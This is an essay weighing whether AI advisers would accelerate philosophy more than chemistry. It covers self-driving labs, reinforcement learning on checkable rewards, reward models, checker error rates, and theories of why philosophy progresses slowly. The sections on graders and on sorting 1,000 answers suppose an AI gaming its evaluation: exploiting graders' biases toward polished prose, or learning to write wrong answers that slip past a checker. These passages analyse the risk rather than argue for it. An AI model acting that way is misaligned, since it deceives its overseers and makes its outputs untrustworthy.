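Another way is to automate the laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the "self-driving laboratory", in which an algorithm chooses experiments and machines carry them out. To find a better catalyst, the algorithm might start with a rough model of how the yield depends on temperature, pressure and ingredients. It picks the conditions to test next, and software turns them into instructions for the equipment, which runs the reaction and measures the product. The algorithm then updates its model and picks again. One such system, Fast-Cat, mapped the best available trade-offs between competing goals for catalysts.

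*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice of experiment as a formula. The laboratory picks whichever experiment has the highest value of

U + ηI − λ(cost) − κ(risk)

where U is how useful the result is likely to be and I is how much the laboratory expects to learn from it. The other three symbols are weights for information, cost and risk. A cheap experiment that would almost certainly confirm what chemists already know scores badly on I, so the algorithm will tend to skip it. After each result, the laboratory updates its beliefs by Bayes's theorem.

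*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a review by Adesiji, Wang, Kuo and colleagues, provides the best available measurement of what this achieves. It compiles published values of the "acceleration factor", which is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a goal divided by the number a self-driving laboratory needs. The median was 6, which means 10 experiments instead of 60. The values ranged widely and tended to be higher when there were more conditions to vary.

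If all of the laboratory work in the ten-year chemistry project became six times faster, it would take one year instead of six, and the whole project would run about 9.6 times faster instead of 1.7 times. Philosophy's speedup of 17 times would still be larger, but by a factor of less than two instead of a factor of ten. Chemistry would match philosophy if laboratory work became about 11 times faster.

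A factor of six is probably too generous for a whole project, because it measures the reduction in experiments rather than in time. Chemists also spend time building equipment, purifying materials and repairing things, and choosing better experiments shortens none of that. If such work takes up half of the six years, the overall speed-up is only about 1.7. The reference strategy may be worse than what a skilled chemist would have done. The factor also describes searches through a known set of conditions, whereas many important discoveries begin when someone thinks of a new thing to vary.

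*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* adds that experiments cost far more than generating text, their results are noisy, and instruments and safety rules limit what a laboratory can try. Noise is particularly hard to reduce because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many measurements, however clever the person or machine planning them.

Six may be too low for other reasons. A superhuman adviser would presumably choose experiments better than the algorithms in these studies. Robots can also work through the night and run many experiments at once, and a count of experiments leaves out the time this saves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if experiments became the main obstacle, people would spend far more on laboratories, move workers into laboratory jobs and later replace those workers with robots. Amodei also expects intelligence to overcome many of the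 limits in the long run, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

A commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That seems right, but nobody can be confident of avoiding them soon, either. Philosophy's advantage in speed may therefore be greatest soon after capable AIs arrive and shrink as laboratories catch up.

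### Judging arguments as philosophy's slow step

Philosophy may have its own slow step in judging whether an argument is good. If judging takes half of a project's time and can't be sped up, making everything else 100 times faster makes the whole project only about 2 times faster. That is barely more than the figure for chemistry without robots (1.7) and far less than the optimistic figure for chemistry with them (9.6).

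How long judging takes depends largely on who does it. An AI could read a paper and list its weak points within minutes, so if people accept its verdict, judging speeds up along with the rest of the thinking. But it is hard to test whether an AI judges philosophy well, so people may insist on judging for themselves, and then judging goes at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something similar in politics, where they think the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions will delay good decisions even if leaders have superintelligent advisers.

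Philosophers could also split the judging with AI. If AI reliably handled nine-tenths of it, the rest would take people 5% of the project's original time, and the speed-up would return to about 17. So the no-experiments argument requires people to trust AI with most of the judging, though not all of it.

Judging philosophy may not take so long, because, as Bentham's Bulldog argues, it is easier to recognise that Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. Some important arguments are also quick to check. Edmund Gettier needed only three pages in 1963 to argue that knowledge is more than justified true belief, and a reader can follow his examples in a few minutes.

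But someone can see that Parfit argues well without knowing whether his conclusions are true. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. In that case, readers could judge the quality of their work fairly quickly and still not know which of them to believe.

### More arguments and more true answers

The speed-up formula estimates how much sooner projects finish, but a finished philosophy project may have produced a wrong argument. Suppose AI advisers wrote 17 years' worth of papers on free will in one year, and the papers supported the rival positions in the same proportions and about as well as existing papers do. Philosophers would have many more objections and replies to consider, but little more reason to favour any one position.

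Experiments slow chemists down, but they also sort good ideas from bad ones and are a large part of why people can rely on chemists' findings. An AI might propose 1,000 catalysts in an afternoon, and testing them might take months, but by the end chemists would know which ones worked. An AI could propose 1,000 solutions to a philosophical paradox just as quickly, and philosophers wouldn't have to wait months for test results, but they would have no experiments to show which solutions were right.

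A field reaches true answers at roughly the rate it produces arguments multiplied by the share of them that lead people to the truth. If philosophers produced arguments 17 times as fast but that share fell from one in ten to one in a hundred, because readers couldn't pick out the good arguments from so many plausible ones, true answers would arrive only 1.7 times as fast, the same as the figure for chemistry without robots. The share could also rise, if AIs reason better than people do. A high value of p doesn't make a rise or a fall in the share more likely.

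Bentham's Bulldog accepts much of this. In the post's most modest scenario, future AIs are better than the best human philosophers at raising objections and stating claims precisely, but they still don't converge on the hardest questions. Bentham's Bulldog also warns that careful reflection may only make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another. An AI that started from a false moral principle could work out the principle's consequences very quickly and still be wrong.

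Faster thinking is most likely to bring true answers where all that is missing is an argument people would accept once they saw it. Gottlob Frege had spent years trying to derive arithmetic from logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 about a contradiction in his system. Frege saw at once that Russell was right, and a fast, tireless critic might have saved him much of that work. Newcomb's problem is less promising, because philosophers on both sides have known the main arguments for decades and still disagree.

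## The case for larger gains where answers can be checked

Frege could see at once that Russell was right because anyone who knows a formal system can check a contradiction in it line by line, but philosophers can rarely check an argument that way. This difference is a reason to expect AI to help most in the fields that are already doing well, contrary to the last two arguments.

The tests that let chemists settle questions would also make AI more useful to them. Developers can use the tests to decide which of a model's attempts to reward in training, and chemists can use them later to sort the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. Later projects can then build on the confirmed results. So the advantage that put chemistry ahead of philosophy would also help it gain more from AI, and the gap between them would widen. On this view, philosophy has so much room for progress because it lacks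 such tests, and an AI would need them to make that progress.

### How training on checkable rewards works

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It can imitate a good mathematician, but it has also learned from bad ones. To improve it, developers let it practise on problems whose answers a program can test. In a common version of the method, one round goes like this:

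1. The model gets a problem, such as an equation to solve or a piece of software to write.
2. It writes several attempts, say 16. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A program tests each attempt by comparing the final number with the known answer, running the software on test cases, or checking every line of a formal proof. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
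4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the words in the attempts with positive scores become more likely and those in the others less likely.

Developers repeat this over many problems. They don't have to explain to the model how to reason. If rechecking its work leads to right answers more often, the model will learn to recheck its work more often. The problems must be neither too easy nor too hard, because when all 16 attempts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from them.

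The reward covers only what the program tests. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, or write software that passes the test cases but fails on everything else. Developers can often deal with this by writing better tests.

Chemistry fits this method less well than mathematics does. A program can check a sum in a fraction of a second, but a chemist's final test is an experiment. Training on 10,000 problems with 16 attempts at each requires 160,000 tests, which would take a laboratory running 100 experiments a day more than four years. Developers would have to rely mostly on published measurements, simulations and questions with known answers. The argument therefore applies most clearly to mathematics and programming. Chemists would still have the second advantage, because they could test the AI's best few proposals in the laboratory.

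### When graders replace the test

No program can carry out the third step for a question such as whether time really passes. The usual substitute is human judgement. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score. If two answers score a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

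1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a − b)</sup>)

The AI then practises writing answers that score highly. Developers can also use another AI as the grader, which is cheaper, but an AI that learned to judge from human writing may share the writers' blind spots.

This kind of reward measures whether graders approve of an answer, which can differ from whether the answer is true. Suppose graders prefer a true answer to an equally well-written false one 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), and a polished answer to an equally true but clumsy one 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1). If the two effects add up in the scores, a polished false answer beats a clumsy true one with odds of 4 to 1.5, or about 73% of the time. The AI would do best by being both polished and right, but it gains more from polish, which is probably also easier to learn.

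Graders' mistakes do less damage if they are random. A grader who is wrong 40% of the time at random still rewards true answers more often than false ones. The difference in average reward is a fifth of what a perfect grader would give, so training might need roughly 25 times as many examples, because random noise shrinks only with the square root of their number. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. If the errors follow a pattern, such as favoring confident prose, more examples will only teach the AI the pattern better. The case that philosophy would gain less therefore depends more on whether an AI can learn to exploit graders' mistakes than on how often they make them.

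### Sorting 1,000 answers

Suppose an AI offers 1,000 answers to a hard question and 10 of them are right. One checker misjudges 0.1% of answers, and another misjudges 40%.

| | Checker wrong 0.1% of the time | Checker wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | about 10 | 6 |
| Wrong answers passed | about 1 | 396 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 91% | 1.5% |

The good checker reduces a mostly useless set of answers to a short list that people can rely on. The poor one rejects four of the right answers and leaves people with 402, nearly all of them wrong.

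Producing more answers doesn't help the poor checker. With 100,000 candidates, it would pass 600 right answers and 39,600 wrong ones, which is the same ratio. In general, if b is the share of candidates that are right and e is the checker's error rate, the share of passed answers that are right is

b(1 − e) / [b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e]

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. For at least half the list to be right, the error rate can be no higher than the share of right answers among the candidates, which is 1% here. This seriously limits how much cheap AI labour can help, because the easiest thing for it to supply is more candidates.

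An AI that proposes better answers would need less checking. If half the candidates were right, even the poor checker's list would be 60% right. But to train an AI to be right half the time, developers would want a good checker. The example also assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. If the AI had learned to write wrong answers that pass 60% of the time, the list would contain 6 right answers and 594 wrong ones, so only 1% would be right, the same as with no checking.

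### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, whom Forethought describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has warned for years that AI may be much worse at philosophy than at science. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. He suggests that philosophy may be able to deal with any kind of problem, but that it is painfully slow.

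Dai calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics in how disputes get settled. A mathematician can end one with a proof, perhaps after a round or two of fixing flaws, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough. Dai has since pointed out, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially. If every argument attracts three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 of them. AI could write them all, but people couldn't read them, and philosophers who have read the same part of the tree already disagree about what follows from it.

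He also compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that may keep revising its answer. The computer counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and the last answer is right, but nobody watching can tell whether the current answer is the last. Developers who trained an AI to imitate how philosophers behave still wouldn't know whether it would end up with the answers philosophers would have reached.

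To explain why imitation is hard, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. Philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and change how they do both because of what they learn. Someone persuaded by Gettier's cases, for example, may become suspicious of neat definitions in general. One shortcut is to train an AI only to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones it rates most highly. Dai gives this "some chance" of working, but he worries about leaving out the other two parts, which are hard to imitate because developers have too few examples of philosophers proposing arguments and can't observe how a philosopher's mind changes.

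The point about imitation is less convincing than the point about checking. A chess program doesn't need to think like a grandmaster, and an AI might likewise do good philosophy without copying how philosophers think. But people can tell from the results of games that chess programs play well, and philosophy has no comparable test.

*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) makes the same case with an analogy. Image generators at the time could produce beautiful landscapes, but they often drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai thought that hands would probably not be very hard to get right, because developers had several ways to fix the problem, but that philosophy had the same difficulties without those remedies.

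| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Are good examples scarce in the training data? | Yes | Yes |
| Can developers easily produce more? | Yes | No |
| Do people understand explicitly what makes an example good? | Yes | No |
| Is it easy to see whether the AI is improving? | Yes | No |

Dai later added that AI-generated hands had become a lot better. This fits his explanation, but it can't confirm the philosophy half of the analogy.

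One commenter on the post asks why the existing philosophical literature and human grading shouldn't be enough. The commenter also expects people to notice if AIs are bad at philosophy, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But people catch bad mathematics by checking it, and the dispute is over whether they can check philosophy the same way. The commenter accepts that evaluation could be difficult and that an AI might produce philosophy that "merely looks good", but sees no reason to single philosophy out, since an AI could also propose economic policies that only look good. That is true, but economists can at least see what happens after a government adopts a policy.

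Another commenter notes that "no good training data" could mean that good examples exist but are hard to find, or that people don't agree on what a good example is. Dai gives some credence to each. If good examples are just hard to find, developers could pay philosophers to pick out the best work, but more money wouldn't resolve a disagreement about what counts as good.

People may also be unable to reason well for long without checks. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai says that he is not making much progress on the subject by himself. One reader argues in the comments that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. If each step in an argument has a 95% chance of being sound, a 20-step argument has only a 36% chance of being sound throughout. A chemist can test the result of one step before going on to the next. The same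 reader doubts that there is any correct way to do philosophy, in which case a better test wouldn't help. Dai says he has also considered that there may be no correct way.

### What a comparative disadvantage leaves open

Dai's conclusion is a warning that AI could be "differentially bad at philosophy". Economists would call this a comparative disadvantage, meaning that AI's lead over people would be smaller in philosophy than in other work. For example, an AI might do chemical reasoning 100 times as fast as a good chemist, but philosophical reasoning only 5 times as fast as a good philosopher. It would have a comparative disadvantage in philosophy even though it would still be a much faster philosopher than any human.

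Such an AI could even speed up philosophy more than chemistry. Under the earlier assumptions about how much of each field's time is spent thinking, philosophy projects would run about 4.2 times faster and chemistry projects only 1.7 times, though laboratory robots could put chemistry ahead. So the AI's skill in each field isn't enough to determine which field gains more, and someone could accept everything Dai says about training and still expect larger relative gains in philosophy.

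In another comment, Dai himself says it is plausible that AI could accelerate philosophy and strategic thinking much more than science and technology, because scientists may have to wait for experimental results. He adds that he isn't sure what follows from this.

Philosophy could gain a lot from AI even if chemistry gains more. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the arrival of writing did, and that philosophical progress is likely to increase significantly as a result.

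The calculation assumes that the faster thinking is as good as the thinking it replaces. Dai's most pessimistic suggestion is that AIs might slow philosophy down in absolute terms, because they could become better at inventing plausible ideas and persuading people of them than at making real progress. Suppose a philosopher reads 200 papers a year and one in 20 is good, so she finds 10 good ones. If AI-written papers cut that share to one in 100 and she can't tell which are good before reading them, she finds two. She learns less each year, even though the total number of good papers may have risen. Journals and search tools could protect her from this if they sorted papers well, but that again requires a good checker.

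### Whether people can recognise good philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they have receded beyond the visible universe. But they are confident about the stars because well-tested physics gives them no reason to think that a star vanishes when it passes out of view. No similar body of tested theory supports claims about the basis of morality.

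A better reason for hope is that many weak judges can add up to a strong one. Each approval from a judge that errs 40% of the time multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds start at 10 to 990, so 17 more approvals than rejections would raise them to about 10 to 1 in the answer's favour. A right answer gets 60 approvals and 40 rejections from every 100 judges on average, so about 85 judges would usually be enough, which is a manageable number for an important question.

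However, the judges must make their mistakes independently. Philosophers who studied the same books and share intuitions will tend to be wrong together, and 85 copies of one AI would be little better than one. The judges must also be right more often than not. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, none of the three main theories of ethics had the support of more than 37% of philosophers, so if exactly one of them is true, most philosophers don't favour it. Asking more philosophers would not change that. They may be much better at spotting a bad argument than at choosing a theory, so their judgement would improve an AI's work mainly by catching bad arguments.

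Bentham's Bulldog claims that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce, but this may also stop being true at high levels of skill. Bentham's Bulldog allows that people might eventually become unable to recognise work better than their own, but would find it a bit surprising if the pattern ended abruptly. According to Forethought's podcast page, Fin Moorhouse, one of its researchers, doubts that having AIs repeatedly evaluate themselves works as well as it would need to.

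AI systems can learn to make something convincing before they can judge it reliably. When Dai reported that image generators had become much better at hands, he also showed several then-leading models a picture of hands with eight fingers in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all counted ten, and ChatGPT 4o counted twelve. Those models date from early 2025 or before and are now well out of date.

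### Impossibility proofs

Some philosophy is as checkable as mathematics. An impossibility proof shows that several attractive claims can't all be true, and a reader can verify it without deciding which of them is false. Population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, has several such proofs. A simple one, based on an argument of Parfit's, compares three possible worlds. It represents each person's welfare as a number, and a life is worth living if that number is above zero.

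| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| B | the same million at 101, and 999 million others at 1 | 1,100 million |
| C | the same billion people as in B, all at 2 | 2,000 million |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has more total welfare, shared equally. If B is better than A and C is better than B, then C should be better than A. But C is a world in which a billion people have lives barely worth living, and most people think it is worse than a world of a million very happy people. Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that such a world is better.

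In 2000, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a more general result from weaker assumptions, which are harder to reject. He showed that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and satisfies these assumptions must accept at least one very counterintuitive conclusion, such as the Repugnant Conclusion.

Developers could train an AI on proofs like these. Once someone has written the assumptions in a formal language, a program can check every line, so developers can reward the AI for valid proofs as they would in mathematics. The program can't check whether the assumptions express what people believe, or whether the theorem is interesting. An AI could produce thousands of valid proofs that no philosopher would want to read, so choosing what to prove would still require judgment.

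A good proof can still make people's beliefs more accurate. The example involves four claims: B is better than A, C is better than B, "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, and C is not better than A. Someone who is 95% sure of each has 5% doubt about each, or 20% in all. But at least one claim is false, so the doubts must add up to at least 100%, and the average confidence can't be higher than 75%. By following the proof, this person learns that their confidence was at least 20 percentage points too high on average.

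The proof doesn't show which of the beliefs we should doubt more. Some utilitarians accept that C is better than A. Other philosophers deny that adding the extra people makes B better than A, and a few deny that C must be better than A if C is better than B and B is better than A. Philosophers have known about this group of problems since the 1980s and still defend all three positions. An AI could find many more inconsistent sets of beliefs, and much faster than people do, but there would again be no test for grading its choice of which belief to give up.

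## Why philosophy has moved slowly, and what each explanation predicts

A superhuman adviser might help philosophers agree on which of their conflicting beliefs to give up, depending on why they haven't agreed already. A better mind might answer a question that is too hard for a human brain, but greater intelligence won't help if the question has no answer. Part of the reason for the disagreement is that philosophers lack a way to check their answers. There are several explanations for why they lack one, and these predict very different gains from AI.

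### Brains poorly suited to philosophy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests the simplest explanation in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* page, he speculates that progress on philosophy's oldest problems has been slow and unsteady because the human cortex is unsuited to the work. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs that can only just walk on their hind legs. If he is right, philosophy could get far better than the best human work.

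The comparison doesn't explain why chemists have done so much better, since evolution didn't prepare people for quantum chemistry either. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers raises the same difficulty about abstract mathematics and highly theoretical science. A good explanation has to identify what human brains handle badly about philosophical questions in particular.

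In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), the philosopher Colin McGinn says he thinks philosophical problems are hard because of the structure of the human mind, not because they are hard in themselves. According to *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), by Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, McGinn holds that people understand things by finding simple parts and the laws by which they combine. Chemistry suits such a mind well, because molecules are atoms that combine in regular ways. McGinn claims that consciousness, the self and free will don't have this structure. For example, people can't see how brain cells produce pain in the way they can see how hydrogen and oxygen make water.

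McGinn concludes that these problems have solutions that human minds can't reach. This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which is only that humans are bad at philosophy. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn extends the idea to every thinking organism, claiming that each has limits on what it can understand.

Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher, has an argument for the same pessimism that doesn't depend on how minds work. Suppose that solving a problem takes a certain level of intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that humans are at 50. If the big philosophical problems needed much less than 50, people would have solved them by now, and it would be a coincidence if they needed just under 50. If people have already solved everything that needs less than 45, and the unsolved problems are spread evenly from 45 to 100, then the chance that a given unsolved problem is within human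 reach is 5 in 55, or about 9%. For an adviser at 80, the chance is 35 in 55, or about 64%.

Chalmers doubts that it would be such a coincidence. Many questions may need roughly human-level intelligence, since humans seem to be only just intelligent enough for a vast range of scientific and mathematical ones. If as many unsolved problems needed an intelligence level between 45 and 50 as needed more than the human level of 50, the chance that people could solve any given one would be 50%. He currently sees no strong reason to favour either view.

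The philosopher Diana Pérez finds McGinn's arguments inconclusive, especially those that assume the mind consists of separate modules. Vlerick and Boudry accuse him of confusing two senses of "understanding", since people may be able to state an answer correctly without grasping it intuitively. Physicists, for example, can use the equations of quantum mechanics without being able to picture what the equations describe. Boudry (2023) adds that people extend their minds with tools, which they can combine in endless ways. He wants anyone who claims that a problem is beyond us to show that no combination of tools would help. Nobody could meet that standard, so failing to meet it doesn't refute McGinn, but it does make his confidence hard to justify.

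McGinn also argues by analogy with animals, whose minds clearly have limits. Daniel Dennett replied that people, unlike monkeys, can understand the questions they can't answer. *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016) defends the analogy by separating limits that involve language from limits that don't. That may leave open the possibility that human minds have such limits too, but it gives no reason to think that free will, for example, is beyond human understanding.

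Both Bostrom's explanation and McGinn's predict that AI could help greatly if its mind is better suited to philosophy than ours. But an AI that learned to think from human writing may have learned to break problems down the way people do, and so share the limitation McGinn describes. Even if it did find solutions, people might not understand them. Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, reports that McGinn thinks we wouldn't understand an alien's solutions, and compares us to dogs being told how a factory makes dog toys. If Vlerick and Boudry are right, people could at least write such a solution down and use it.

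### Solved problems that leave philosophy

According to Chalmers, the most popular explanation among philosophers is that when philosophy succeeds on a question, the question comes to be counted as science. On this view, only the leftover questions are still called philosophy, so continued disagreement about them is unsurprising.

The effect on philosophy's record can be extreme. Suppose people in 1700 had 100 philosophical questions, and researchers have since settled 40, all of which now belong to sciences. The 60 questions still in philosophy are all unsettled, so philosophy appears to have made no progress, although people have answered 40% of the original list.

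Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay that won a prize in a competition on automating both, describes how a new science separates. Philosophical reasoning, in his account, means finding a set of concepts that divides a confusing subject into parts that people can study separately. If L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and so on are the details of some system, and H is a short description of it in the new concepts, then good concepts satisfy

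P(L<sub>i</sub> | H, all the other details) ≈ P(L<sub>i</sub> | H)

His example is a spinning gear. Someone who knows its material and how fast it turns learns almost nothing more about one piece of the gear by examining the others. Good concepts must also work across a whole subject, as atoms and molecules do for every chemical reaction. Phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released, failed this test because it needed positive mass in materials like wood, which get lighter when they burn, and negative mass in metals, which get heavier.

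Chemistry counts as one of philosophy's successes, since it was close to alchemy until people found the right concepts. Some of the difference in speed comes from comparing the subjects at different stages, because today's chemists work with concepts others have already found, while philosophers are still looking for theirs.

Chalmers accepts part of this explanation but points out that the new sciences often left the biggest questions unanswered. Psychologists haven't settled how the mind relates to the body, and linguists haven't settled the deepest questions about meaning. He also argues that how we name fields can explain why the questions still called philosophical are unsolved, but not why these particular questions were left over. Unless the question of free will has stayed unsolved for two thousand years by chance, something about it must make it hard.

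Much of what AI achieved in philosophy would also be credited to other fields. If advisers settled 30 of the remaining 60 questions and 25 of those became sciences, philosophy departments could claim only five. A fair test would fix the list of questions in advance and track each one even if it moved to another field, which is close to how Chalmers measures convergence.

The size of the gain would depend on whether AI can find new concepts as well as use existing ones. Ruthenis thinks that finding new concepts takes more computation than using existing ones, because it involves trying many ways of dividing up a subject. He also thinks that such discoveries often depend on a few people, but argues that human-level and superhuman AIs could make them. If he is right, AI could found new sciences much faster than people have, and philosophy would still look unsettled.

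### Too few people and poor incentives

Philosophy may also be slow because too little work goes into it. Ruthenis thinks the field can't easily grow because it lacks the clear definitions of good work that would help it attract funding. AI advisers could do as much work as millions of extra philosophers, but the benefit depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish.

In a simple model, results are proportional to L<sup>k</sup>, where L is the amount of work and k measures how strongly results increase with extra work. If k is 1, a hundred times as much work produces a hundred times as many results. If k is 0.5, because people duplicate one another's efforts and solve the easiest problems first, it produces ten times as many, and if k is 0.2, about 2.5 times as many.

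The historical evidence suggests a low k for the big questions. The Aristotelian Society paper notes that professional philosophers' output has grown over the long term without bringing convergence. It suggests this may be because philosophers are reluctant to take one another's findings for granted, so nobody combines their answers to small questions. Some even regard relying on other experts as contrary to the spirit of philosophy. An AI could check thousands of small results and combine them, which might raise k considerably. But philosophers would then have to rely on the AI instead of on each other, and they might be just as reluctant to do that.

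Past work in philosophy may have been useful even though philosophers haven't converged. Daily Nous' *In Which Areas of Philosophy Should We Expect Faster Progress?* (2023) compares philosophy to building a house, where people can make progress before any wall goes up. If philosophers have been laying foundations, extra work could suddenly start to produce answers. But unlike builders, philosophers have no plan that shows how much is left to do.

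Incentives may matter as much as numbers. Chalmers suggests that philosophers may gain more than scientists do from disagreeing, and may tolerate dissent more. Philosophers' opinions also follow influential people. The distinction between statements true by meaning and statements true because of facts was unpopular for decades after W. V. Quine attacked it, and Chalmers thinks this was partly due to Quine's standing in the profession. An AI has no career to protect, but training that rewards pleasing answers could distort its views in other ways.

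Chalmers doubts that funding and incentives explain why the human genome project succeeded while the mind–body problem remains open. This seems right, because scientists also have careers and rivalries, and no plausible increase in funding would have made the mind–body problem as manageable as reading DNA. If philosophy has moved slowly mainly because too little work has been done, AI should bring large gains at first, mostly on small, neglected questions, and then slower gains.

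### Arguments that opponents can reject

Chalmers's own partial explanation is that philosophical arguments rarely force anyone to agree. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, and nearly everyone accepts both. Philosophers sometimes start from equally secure claims, but they almost always need further premises to reach an interesting conclusion, and an opponent can reject those premises without giving up much.

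Suppose a valid argument has three premises, and someone gives each premise 80% but the conclusion only 10%. These beliefs conflict. The doubts about the premises add up to 60%, so the conclusion must be at least 40% likely. The person can fix this by raising the conclusion 30 points or by lowering each premise 10 points. Lowering a debatable premise by 10 points is easy, so a committed opponent of the conclusion will usually do that. If the premises were well-tested observations at 99.9%, keeping the conclusion at 10% would mean lowering them by about 30 points on average, which few scientists would consider reasonable.

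Dietrich says that when the consequentialists in his department argue for their view, their colleagues draw distinctions and find false premises, and nobody changes sides. Chalmers calls the usual result "sophisticated disagreement", in which arguments have eliminated the crude versions of a theory and its supporters have developed better ones.

New methods have done little to change this. Relativity, for example, creates difficulties for presentism, the view that only the present exists, because it gives the universe no single present moment. Some philosophers still defend modified versions of presentism. Chalmers lists formal logic, experiments on people's intuitions and several other recent approaches, and finds that none has brought agreement on the big questions. An AI that used the same methods faster might not bring agreement either.

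Chalmers admits that this explanation is fairly shallow. It doesn't explain why philosophy has so few premises that everyone accepts. Scientists can also save almost any theory by changing an assumption, but eventually other scientists stop taking the changes seriously. Philosophers rarely reach that point, perhaps because their evidence is weaker.

If disputed premises are the problem, better arguments may bring little convergence, but they could still be useful. Chalmers thinks an argument can give one person knowledge even when others reject it, and that it may persuade undecided people. Dietrich observes that scientists seldom convert their opponents either, and that new theories win by convincing the next generation. AI might therefore change philosophy mostly through students. It would have a much larger effect if it found premises that nobody could comfortably deny, but philosophers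 have long searched for these with little success.

### No facts to find

Perhaps some philosophical questions have no correct answer. Chalmers describes objective truth as a kind of magnet for opinion, so people have less reason to converge on questions that have no objectively true answer. He has some sympathy with this view about ethics and certain questions about what exists. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, 56% favoured the view that there are moral facts and 28% rejected it.

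The main objection is that this explanation covers only some of philosophy. Chalmers notes that even if there are no moral facts, we still need to explain why philosophers disagree about whether there are any. He doesn't find it plausible that no philosophical question has an objective answer.

If a question has no answer, an adviser can't find one, although convincing people that there is none would be a major achievement. An adviser has better prospects if the answer depends on people's own attitudes. It could ask someone about several hundred moral cases, point out where her judgements conflict and ask which she would rather give up. It could then predict what she would endorse after more thought. Unlike most philosophical claims, this prediction would be testable, since she could reflect for a year and then report her view. The test would be fair only if the adviser hadn't talked her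 into the answer. Also, two people who reflected equally well might end up with different moralities.

Disputes about words are easier to resolve. Chalmers thinks that debates about free will, for instance, arise partly because people use "free" in different ways. An AI could replace the disputed word with a separate term for each meaning and check whether any disagreement remained. This should bring quick progress where the dispute is mostly about words. But Chalmers says that something substantive often remains, and he doubts that the mind–body problem is merely verbal.

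### Disagreement about the record

These explanations assume that philosophy has moved slowly. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, says that philosophers have solved a reasonable number of big problems, and that people miss this because they expect the wrong kind of solution. His main example is Descartes' argument that the mind can't be physical. It relied on three claims that can't all be true:

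1. All truths are truths about extension (taking up space) or follow from them.
2. Truths about thought, if there are any, aren't truths about extension and don't follow from them.
3. There are truths about thought.

Descartes rejected the first claim. He took matter to be nothing but extension, so he concluded that materialism was false. Scientists and philosophers later concluded that matter is whatever fills space, so the first claim can be false even if everything is material. Stoljar counts Descartes' problem as solved. He says the same of David Hume's argument that people can't rationally predict the future from the past, which assumed that evidence must logically guarantee a conclusion. Philosophers now generally reject that assumption.

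Critics reply that new problems have replaced the old ones and that people still argue about minds and matter. Stoljar answers that this happens in every field. A historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though someone can now ask what caused the First. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a reply to Stoljar, argues that some controversies about the mind have hardly changed since the seventeenth century.

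Stoljar is persuasive about the particular arguments, but showing that Descartes gave a bad reason to deny that the mind is physical does little to settle whether it is. Stoljar's examples do suggest that AI could be good at finding the hidden assumption that makes a problem look impossible. They also make a large proportional speedup less likely. If his way of counting raised philosophy's starting figure in the earlier example from 2 results a year to 10, the same 18 extra results would make it 2.8 times as fast instead of ten times.

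Dietrich, by contrast, says that philosophy has made no progress at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. The physics and biology lectures shock him so much that he faints, but in the metaphysics class he understands the discussion and starts correcting the professor. Dietrich notes that physicists learn relativity from modern textbooks rather than Einstein's papers, while philosophers still study the original works of Frege and Wittgenstein. He blames the lack of progress on points of view that always clash, each of which makes a different answer look right. He is certain that any powerful intelligences after humans will face the same philosophy, which implies that AI advisers would make no difference.

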